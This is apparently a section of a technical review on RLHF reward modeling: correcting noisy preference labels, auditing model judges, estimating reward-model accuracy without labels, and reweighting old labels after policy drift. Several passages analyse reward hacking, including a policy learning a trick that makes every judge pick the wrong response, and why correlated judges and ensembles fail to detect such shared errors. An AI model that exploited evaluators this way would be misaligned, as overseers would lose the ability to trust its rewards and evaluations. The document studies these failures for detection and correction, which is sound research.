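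| | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.45$ | $\rho = 0.49$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the loss for the observed label | 1.33 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Weight on the loss for the opposite label | −0.33 | −4.5 | −24.5 |
| Corrected loss if the label is right | −0.02 | −4.19 | −24.19 |
| Corrected loss if the label is wrong | 1.65 | 5.81 | 25.81 |
| Labels needed for a standard error of 0.02 | 1,100 | 62,000 | 1.6 million |

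At $\rho = 0.2$, four labels in five contribute −0.02 and the fifth contributes 1.65, which averages to 0.31. At 0.45 the average is still right, but it is a small difference between large numbers. At 0.5 the labels are random and the formula divides by zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for training that grows with $1/(1-2\rho)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The same guarantee therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels at 0.2 as at 0, and 100 times as many at 0.45.

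Training without any correction tolerates a fair amount of random label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels reached 84.3% average accuracy on a benchmark. Replacing half of the labels with random ones, which flips about a quarter of all labels, lowered this to 75.7%. With all labels random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

### Training reward models on flipped labels

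Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the prediction rather than the loss. If the reward model gives the labeled winner a probability $p$ of being better, then a label with flip rate $\rho$ should name that response with probability $(1-\rho)p + \rho(1-p)$. Training maximizes this probability for the labels it sees. With $\Delta$ as the winner's lead in score and $a = \rho/(1-\rho)$, the loss is, up to a constant,

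$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}.$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same likelihood two years earlier and called it biased, because its average over random label flips does not equal the loss on clean labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues call it unbiased because, at the right flip rate, minimizing it produces the same model as training on clean labels. Both descriptions are correct because they use "bias" in different senses, but only the subtractive formula estimates risk.

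For training, the likelihood version did better than the subtractive correction. The experiments used a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels deliberately flipped in addition to any existing errors. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses from the starting policy, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the policy's default output. Averaged over datasets and flip rates, the picks of a 3-billion-parameter reward model won 75.5% of the time with the standard loss, 75.7% with the subtractive correction and 79.4% with the likelihood version. The picks of a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 63.9%, 65.9% and 70.1% of the time, respectively. On a third dataset, the subtractive correction helped one 8-billion-parameter model by almost 10 points and hurt another by 5, while the likelihood version improved both.

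The policy did not change in these experiments. The flip rate was unknown, and Wang, Liu and colleagues tuned it like any other training setting. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain. When people disagree, a high setting makes the model overconfident. With an assumed rate of 40%, any majority above 60% pushes the model toward complete confidence.

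The new loss also levels off for pairs on which the model strongly contradicts the label. This keeps the model from memorizing wrong labels, but it also weakens the effect of correct ones. With an assumed label error rate of 20%, if the model scores the rejected response 5 points higher than the preferred one, the gradient is only 2% of its usual size. After policy drift, labels that contradict a confident reward model may be the most useful for correcting it.

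### Learning from what users copy

Chatbot users produce weak labels on the chatbot's current outputs at no extra cost, for example when they copy an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on such actions in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They treat a copied response as good. If the user didn't copy a response, it may have been bad, or the user may have liked it without copying it.

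This is positive-unlabeled learning with a complication. People often copy factual answers they like but rarely copy lines from a casual chat, so silence means different things in different conversations. The method, ImplicitRM, therefore trains two networks. One estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes a response, and the other the probability $t$ that the user acts on a liked response. A copy then has probability $pt$. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the response anyway is

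$$\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, the probability that a user liked a response they didn't copy is 13% if users copy 90% of what they like, and 57% if they copy only 10%. The training loss counts the uncopied response as a positive example weighted by this probability, and as a negative example with the remaining weight.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the probabilities are the true ones. But the probabilities come from the two networks being trained, one of which is the reward model. We can also learn only the product $pt$ from copying. A response that users copy 30% of the time fits $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$ as well as $p = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$, so we cannot separate how good a response is from how copyable it is using the data alone.

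Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, split the ratings into good and bad at the median, and simulated who would act instead of observing real users. The simulated chance of acting depended on whether the response was good but not on the kind of conversation, so the data lacked the complication that motivates the method. The table gives the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained ($R^2$) on unmodified test data.

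| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabeled estimator | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the first two datasets, most of the gain comes from the older idea that users may approve of a response without giving feedback. The best competing method was within 0.05 of ImplicitRM on each dataset. Learning $t$ still helped, since freezing that network lowered $R^2$ on the third dataset from 0.79 to 0.65.

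In a final test, the policy did change, but only after the reward model was finished. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on a safety benchmark to 0.93, compared with 0.84 when the policy was trained with a reward model that treats silence as dislike. This shows that the reward model was useful over a short run, but Wang, Yang and colleagues did not measure how accurate it remained on the policy's new responses.

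### Auditing a model judge

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids the random-order problem by defining the classes differently. A language model judges pairs of responses, and each verdict is positive if a human would agree with it. The share of positives is then the judge's accuracy, which need not be one half.

PUAudit converts each response into a vector using a frozen reward model, and represents each verdict as the direction from the loser's vector to the winner's. It starts with verdicts that humans have confirmed and discards about half of them as outliers. It then matches a fixed fraction of the unconfirmed verdicts to the remaining confirmed ones, pairing those with similar directions, and reverses verdicts with weak matches. The fraction is an estimate of the class share, measured by how often the judge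 agrees with humans on held-out labels. PUAudit outputs corrected verdicts rather than an estimate of risk.

On existing human comparisons of chatbot responses, the results varied with the judge. For Mistral 7B, agreement with humans rose by 8 to 26 points, depending on the type of question. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but that is only 1.1 points better than reversing every verdict, which would have given 62.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +6.9 points. For a third judge, agreement fell by 12 points on one type of question, which had only 172 examples.

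The choice of vectors mattered even more. On a second benchmark, average agreement started at 69.4%. It rose to 73.9% with vectors from a reward model but fell to 61.3% with vectors from one general-purpose text encoder. With another encoder, the method reversed every verdict, so agreement fell to 30.6%.

The policy did not change in this study either. The closest test to drift was one where Zhang and colleagues padded responses, changed their tone or added irrelevant text. The audit recovered much of the agreement lost to these changes. But its theory assumes that human-approved improvements all point in roughly the same direction. In the length example, the confirmed verdicts on old outputs point toward longer responses. If a judge wrongly picked the longer of two 400-word responses, its verdict would match that direction and pass the audit, and a correct verdict would look suspicious.

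### When the noise rate changes with the policy

In these studies, "unbiased" means unbiased for the distribution that the training pairs came from. Removing label noise from the old policy's pairs gives the risk on the old policy, $L_{\pi_1}$, but does not correct for drift. Lu and colleagues found a related problem in experiments on handwritten digits, where a standard correction for flipped labels performed much worse as covariate shift increased.

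Collecting noisy labels on the new outputs solves that problem, but the noise rate may have changed as well. If the formula assumes a flip rate $\rho$ and the true rate is now $r$, the expected estimate is

$$\ell + \frac{r-\rho}{1-2\rho}\,(\ell' - \ell).$$

When $r$ is higher than assumed, the estimator overstates the loss on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and understates it on pairs that it ranks wrongly. Suppose a model judge disagreed with people on 20% of the old pairs. On new responses of about 400 words, the judge always picks the longer one, as the linear reward model does, but people always prefer the shorter one, so the true flip rate is 100%. For a pair of 375 and 425 words, the reward model's loss is 1.31, but the estimate is −0.02. More labels from the same judge would reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias.

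User actions have the same weakness. Suppose users like 60% of responses and copy half of those, or 30% of all responses. The new policy then writes answers that are just as good but too long to paste, so users copy only 40% of the responses they like, or 24% of all responses. Someone who still assumes that users copy half of the responses they like would conclude that they like only 48% of responses, when they still like 60%.

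Knowing the judge's average error rate is not enough if its errors are concentrated on particular pairs. Suppose the reward model and the judge are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and the corrected error rate is (32 − 20)/60, or 20%. If they are wrong on the same pairs, they never disagree, and the formula gives −33%. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the flip rate vary from one response to the next and calibrates these rates with a few clean labels, because noisy labels alone generally cannot determine them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that corrections relying on estimated flip rates can be brittle in reward modeling.

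*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a correction while the policy is changing, on math and coding tasks. Before training, it measures how often the reward model accepts wrong answers ($\rho^+$) and rejects right ones ($\rho^-$). It creates the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or inserting bugs into working code. At every later step, it subtracts $\rho^+$ from each reward and divides by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. But the training method then compares each response with the average of its group, so $\rho^+$ cancels and the correction only multiplies all differences by the same constant. It cannot lower the reward of a new kind of wrong answer that the policy has learned to get accepted. Measuring the rates again during training would require correct verdicts on the policy's current answers. An answer key or a test suite can often supply these for math and code, but people have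 to supply them for stories or advice.

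## Can unlabeled outputs show that a reward model has become inaccurate?

Knowing that a reward model has become inaccurate is useful even without a way to repair it, because developers can stop training, go back to an earlier checkpoint or pay for new human labels. Detection also requires less information than repair. It requires only one number, the reward model's risk on current outputs, rather than a correct verdict on every pair. It still requires an assumption, because the same old labels and new outputs can occur whether or not the reward model is wrong. One possible assumption is that several judges make their mistakes independently.

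### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges each pick the better response in a large number of unlabeled pairs, and judge $v$ is right with probability $a_v$. Suppose also that, once we know which response is really better, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

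Let $m_v = 2a_v - 1$, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation then becomes $2A_{12} - 1 = m_1m_2$. The other two pairs of judges give equations of the same form, and solving all three gives

$$m_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then $m_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. So $m_1$ is 0.8, and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3, all without any labeled pairs. Two judges would not be enough, since 74% agreement also fits two judges who are each right about 85% of the time.

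The square root doesn't show whether the judges do better or worse than chance. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time produce the same agreement rates as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because reversing every verdict doesn't change which judges agree. To settle this, one can assume that the judges do better than chance, or have people label a few pairs. If judge 1's accuracy is either 90% or 10%, checking five pairs and going with the majority picks the wrong option less than 1% of the time. Labeling is safer under policy drift, because a reward model can become worse than chance. In the length example, the linear reward model ranks every pair of 400-word responses backwards.

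### From agreement to expected loss

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends this idea from right-or-wrong verdicts to losses such as the logistic loss. It assumes that the input splits into three groups of features that are independent given the true label. The loss must also be a sum of one term that doesn't involve the label and one term for each group.

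For two classes, let $h_v$ be a number computed from group $v$, such as its contribution to the score. Let $\mu_v^+$ and $\mu_v^-$ be the averages of $h_v$ over true positives and true negatives, and $q$ the share of positives. Independence then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h_v] = q\,\mu_v^+ + (1-q)\,\mu_v^-,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h_v h_w] = q\,\mu_v^+\mu_w^+ + (1-q)\,\mu_v^-\mu_w^- \quad (v \neq w),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2h_3] = q\,\mu_1^+\mu_2^+\mu_3^+ + (1-q)\,\mu_1^-\mu_2^-\mu_3^-.$$

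Unlabeled data are enough to estimate the left-hand sides. The seven equations have seven unknowns, the six conditional averages and $q$. Solving them gives the average of each group's term under the true label, and these averages determine the risk.

For a reward model and randomly ordered pairs, one can do this by hand. Let the first response's lead in score be $\Delta = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3$, with one part from each group of features. Here $q$ is one half, and swapping the responses reverses every lead, so $\mu_v^- = -\mu_v^+$. The first and last lines then reduce to $0 = 0$. The middle one gives

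$$\mu_1^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_1\Delta_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta_1\Delta_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_2\Delta_3]},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average lead that the first group of features gives to the truly better response. The risk under the logistic loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2})\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3).$$

The method does not require the old and new outputs to overlap, or even human preferences to stay the same. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it grows without limit as a group's features become uninformative. The sign ambiguity remains, since the method can't determine which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang report the lowest risk over all possible assignments of the classes. This "optimistic risk" equals the true risk if the model is, on average, aligned with the correct labels. For training, they use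 a few labels or a related task to obtain a "seed model" that meets this condition, and start from there.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, altered so that the assumption would hold. Each image combined three random images of the same digit, with every third pixel coming from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of these, dimmed the test images more and more, and estimated the risk from 10,000 unlabeled images. The estimates were accurate across the range of distortion. When they used the method to retrain the classifier, it did worse than the original under mild distortion but much better under strong distortion. They left open what happens when the three groups are not completely independent.

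### The shape of the scores

An earlier method needs only one model. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2010) assumes that a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution within each class, and that the class shares are known and unequal. The unlabeled scores then form two overlapping bell curves of known relative size. Fitting the curves gives their centers and widths, which determine the expected loss. On six newsgroup classification tasks whose training and test sets had different mixes of topics, the estimated loss differed from the true loss by 0.005 to 0.024, while the true loss ranged from 0.47 to 0.71.

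Randomly ordered pairs have equal class shares, so the fit doesn't identify which curve belongs to which class. The normality assumption can also fail badly. In the length example, suppose people always choose the longer of two old responses and the shorter of two new ones. The reward model's leads form one bell curve centered on zero in both cases. The fit gives two identical curves and an estimated error rate of 50% both times, but the true rate is 0% on the old responses and 100% on the new ones.

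### Judges that share their errors

Reward models are unlikely to make independent errors, because developers usually train them on the same comparisons, often starting from the same pretrained model. Training a policy against several of them adds to the problem, because the policy drifts toward responses that they all score too highly. If the reward is the average of three models' scores, an error that raises all three scores adds three times as much reward as an error of the same size in only one.

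Suppose the policy learns a trick that makes all three judges from the earlier example choose the wrong response on some fraction of the new pairs. On the remaining pairs, the judges are as accurate and independent as before. The table compares their true accuracies with the agreement formula's estimates.

| Pairs with the trick | Agreement of judges 1 and 2 | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
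|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| 10% | 77% | 81%, 72%, 63% | 90%, 83%, 74% |
| 20% | 79% | 72%, 64%, 56% | 91%, 85%, 78% |
| 50% | 87% | 45%, 40%, 35% | 94%, 92%, 87% |

The estimated accuracies rise while the actual accuracies fall. The formula attributes all agreement between the judges to accuracy, so every mistake they share raises the estimates.

Correlations like those in the table occur in real models. With the trick in 20% of pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors is 0.45. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 for three frontier models from different companies. On average, the models were right on 92% of 400 preference pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With these figures, the agreement formula would give an error rate of about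 3% instead of 8%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same models matched the reference label only 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60, and the formula would put their accuracy at 91%. Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels, but those could hardly explain a 20-point gap.

Some judges have less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one on the first dataset. But the small models were right only 66% of the time on that dataset, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20 with one another, so three mutually independent judges are still hard to find.

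Agreement among many judges is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also tried accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene algorithm, the classic way to infer annotators' accuracies from their agreement. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

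*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges from their votes alone, and attributes it to overlapping pretraining data, similar architectures and reused prompts. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the judges' scores can detect an error that all judges share equally. If any function of the response is added to the true quality and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. This is the two-worlds argument for any number of judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which estimates judges' reliability without labels, likewise warns that better agreement does not mean that shared biases are gone.

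### Disagreement as a warning

When two judges choose different responses, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 34% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 34%, however correlated their errors are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar logic to raise an alarm without labels, by working out every evaluation of the judges that is consistent with their responses. But low disagreement doesn't prove that error rates are low. With the trick in 20% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 disagree on only 27% of them, although their error rates add up to 72%.

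The same holds for scores. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. Afrin and Shihab show that the error of the average score and the expected disagreement (the variance among the models' scores) are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

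Averaging more models reduces their individual errors but not $c$, and $c$ doesn't affect how much the models disagree. Averaging is still useful. When Afrin and Shihab used reward models to pick among sampled answers to math problems, averaging five models instead of one reduced how much the score overstated the chosen answer's quality. The answers came from a weak generator that solved 3% of the problems, and averaging raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points.

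How well disagreement between reward models tracks their error varies in practice. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that scores varied substantially across ten reward models trained on the same data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that, for ensembles and several other methods, predictions with low estimated uncertainty were generally more accurate than randomly selected ones, but the benefit was inconsistent across datasets and metrics. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty-estimation methods on accuracy and calibration and found that the reward model's size and the model it was initialized from mattered most. Afrin and Shihab note Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

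These tests used fixed datasets, whereas *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement while training policies against three reward models. The policy whose responses were closest to the reward models' training data had the highest disagreement, 2.09 compared with 1.80 for the policy furthest away. Distance from the training data and disagreement are both common warning signs, but they ranked these two policies in opposite order. The study can't establish which sign was right, because it compared only three policies and its measure of overoptimization, which divides by each run's starting scores, fell to about minus three million for one of them.

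### Distance from the training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a label-free warning with measured accuracy. Dai, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to also predict the next token of the responses in its own training data. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any token whose predicted probability fell below a chosen cutoff. They then collected responses throughout reinforcement learning, paired each with one from the starting policy, and checked the reward model's rankings against those of a gold reward model.

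The reward model was right on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on 58.1% of pairs of unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training. If both accuracies stay fixed, a rise in that share from 20% to 60% would lower overall accuracy from about 72% to 65%. A developer could track this decline without new labels, but only after measuring the two accuracies once, and only while they stay the same. Even then, knowing that a pair is unsupported doesn't show that the reward model misranked it, since the model still ranked most unsupported pairs correctly.

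In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps mainly what is relevant to preferences. They then measure how far a new response's representation lies from those of the starting policy's responses, scaled by how much those vary in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the share of outliers serves as a warning of overoptimization. Across four language models and 15 datasets, overoptimized responses consistently appeared as outliers. However, GPT-4 decided which responses were overoptimized, so the study tested the warning against another model's judgment rather than human judgment.

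Applied to length alone, this test would flag about 6% of responses when the policy averages 175 words, 92% at 250 words and nearly all at 400. It would flag the same share whether people liked 250 words best, or preferred longer responses at every length and the reward model was right throughout. Distance shows that the old labels are no longer good evidence that the reward model is accurate, which is a good reason to collect new ones, but it doesn't show that the reward model is wrong.

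The policy's internal activations may also help show that a reward model has become inaccurate. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's hidden states differed clearly between overoptimized and normal responses, but they illustrated this with only eight responses of each kind.

### Taking the model's confidence at face value

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 73% of the time when it is 73% confident. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its accuracy can be estimated without labels. A model can stay calibrated through some changes in the policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, as the policy's answers changed, the judge's probabilities tracked their true accuracy about twice as closely as a comparison judge's did.

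The linear reward model in the length example, however, is equally confident about the old pair and the new one. Its confidence therefore implies an expected loss of 0.58 on each, but the true loss is 0.31 on the old pair and 1.31 on the new one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* could rule out this kind of failure because its questions had known answers.

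## Can old human labels be reweighted to fit the new policy?

Developers can retrain the reward model with more weight on the old human-labeled responses that resemble what the new policy would write, and less on the rest. This works only if the old responses overlap enough with the new ones.

In a milder version of the length example, people like 180 words best and prefer whichever of two responses is closer to that length. The old policy averages 150 words, as before, and the new one averages 200, both with a standard deviation of 25. People prefer the longer response in about 96% of old pairs, so a straight line fitted to them slopes upward. They prefer the shorter response in 87% of the new policy's pairs, so the line should slope downward. But a dataset of 278,496 old pairs, the size that Ackermann and colleagues used, would contain about 12,500 in which people chose the shorter response.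 Giving those pairs more weight can reverse the slope without new labels.

### Why more old labels are not enough

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model with the lowest risk on the old policy's outputs, and $\theta^*$ the one with the lowest risk on the current policy's outputs. Training on more and more old labels leads to $\theta^\circ$. By the definition of $\theta^*$,

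$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

so the fitted model is generally an inconsistent estimate of $\theta^*$. Because each policy update follows the reward model's scores, Ackermann and colleagues point out that the updates generally become inconsistent too, from the second one on.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. A curve that can peak at 180 words would need no weights if there were enough old pairs on both sides of the peak, and weighting those pairs would only make the fit noisier.

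### The weight of a pair

An importance weight is the probability of an example under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Multiplying each loss by this weight turns an average over old examples into an average over new ones, because the old probability cancels:

$$\sum_z P_{\text{old}}(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(z)}{P_{\text{old}}(z)}\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z)\,\ell(z).$$

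The probability of a labeled pair has the same four factors as before, so its weight is

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The human preference is unknown, but it cancels out of the weight if people would still judge the same pair the same way. In the milder example, a pair of responses with 190 and 200 words gets a weight of about 25, and a pair with 125 and 175 words gets 0.02.

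Most applications of importance weighting require estimating this ratio from samples of both distributions. The ratio is easier to get for language models because a policy can compute the probability of any given text. Off-policy corrected reward modeling, a method from Ackermann and colleagues, needs the old labeled pairs and the probabilities that the two policies assign to them, but no new labels or samples. All its information about drift comes from those probabilities.

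The method needs probabilities from the policy that wrote the old responses, but many preference datasets mix responses from several models, some of which don't provide probabilities. Computation is a smaller obstacle. For a policy with 1 billion parameters on eight GPUs, computing the weights for each correction took about 10 minutes and retraining the reward model took 42 minutes. Reinforcement learning took more than 500 minutes in total.

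### What the weights cost

Reweighting requires the old policy to give some probability to everything the new policy might write, which is called the support condition. Otherwise, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero, and no old data would represent those outputs. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every string a probability above zero.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$. If no loss exceeds $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

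$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal F) + W\,C\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal F)$ measures how well this kind of reward model can fit random noise in $N$ pairs. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent. But the largest weight $W$ multiplies both terms. The second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a $W$ of 20 requires 400 times as many labels as a $W$ of 1 for the same guarantee.

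In language models, $W$ can be enormous because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. Suppose the new policy makes every token of a 106-token response 10% more probable. The ratio for that response is $1.1^{106}$, or about 24,000. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 600 million.

The bound covers the worst case. A more typical measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

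$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

Suppose the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with variance $v$. Importance weights average 1, so the mean logarithm must be $-v/2$. The average squared weight is then $e^{v}$, which gives an effective sample size of about $N e^{-v}$. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, $v$ is four times the KL divergence between the policies.

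| KL divergence from the old policy | Variance of the log-weights | Effective number of pairs, out of 278,496 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 1 | 102,000 |
| 0.5 nats | 2 | 38,000 |
| 2 nats | 8 | 93 |
| 2.5 nats | 10 | 13 |
| 5 nats | 20 | less than 1 |

The third row shows the milder length example, where 93 effective pairs are enough to notice that the shorter response wins 87% of the time but too few to learn anything subtle. At a variance of 10, about 220 of the 278,496 pairs account for half the total weight. Policies drift much further than this in practice. Ackermann and colleagues' plots extend to about 80 nats, where the raw weights would leave practically no data.

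### Weights close to one

There are two common ways to tame such weights, at the price of some bias. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and 0 removes it. Relative weighting instead compares the new policy's distribution with a mixture of the old and the new:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{P_{\text{new}}}{\alpha P_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{new}}}.$$

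This can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Ackermann and colleagues used both in their language-model experiments, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$.

An exponent of 0.001 removes nearly all of the correction. A raw weight of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, becomes $e^{0.02}$, or 1.02. If relative weighting is also used, the ratio can't exceed 10 before flattening, so by the published formula no pair's weight can exceed 1.0023. Pairs that the new policy would be unlikely to write can lose somewhat more weight, but a pair would need a raw weight of about $e^{-105}$ to count 10% less than normal. Almost all of the old pairs therefore remain in use, and the weighted loss stays close to the ordinary one.

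Ackermann and colleagues describe this setting as roughly the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. But responses in their chatbot experiments had 106 tokens, so a true geometric mean would have an exponent of about 0.01 for one response or 0.005 for a pair.

Stronger weights did not reliably raise the policy's win rate. In single runs with one retraining, the win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001 and no relative weighting, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. Standard training reached 64.4%. If the weights caused the ten-point gain, a thirtyfold change in the exponent would probably have changed the win rate more.

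### Results with a gold reward model

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, it labeled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and trained the policy against it for 100,000 samples. They then retrained the reward model on the same labels, reweighted for the current policy, and resumed training the policy. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with one fixed reward model. For the largest policy, both their method and the baseline used GRPO, a related algorithm.

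The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to the reference response in the dataset.

| | Starting policy | Fixed reward model | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
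| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for the three trained policies, and the other rows come from single runs. The method won in every setting, though by only 2 to 4 points on the chatbot tasks. It also beat Reward Learning on Policy, which trains the reward model on the new outputs, wherever Ackermann and colleagues ran both. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a weak PPO baseline, which reached 47.3% where direct preference optimization reached 64.8%.

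The gain also appeared with a different gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano labeled the training pairs and judged the summaries, Pythia 1B's win rate was 57.0% with PPO, 62.9% after one retraining and 70.4% after two.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Besides reweighting the labels, at each retraining the method resets PPO's value function (its running estimate of expected reward) and moves the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one, on the grounds that the new reward model should be accurate there.

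Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one random seed.

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain. Retraining the reward model once adds 1.1 points, and retraining it twice adds 4.2 in total. Differences of this size could be chance, because the full method with one retraining and the same settings scored 68.6% in this test but 74.4% in the test of different exponents.

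The remaining few points may not come from the weights either, because no run retrained the reward model without them. Retraining on the same labels could help by itself, since reward models trained on the same data can give quite different scores. A policy that has learned to exploit one model's accidental errors may lose that advantage when a second model replaces it. An unweighted retraining run would take little compute and would show whether the weights account for the remaining gain.

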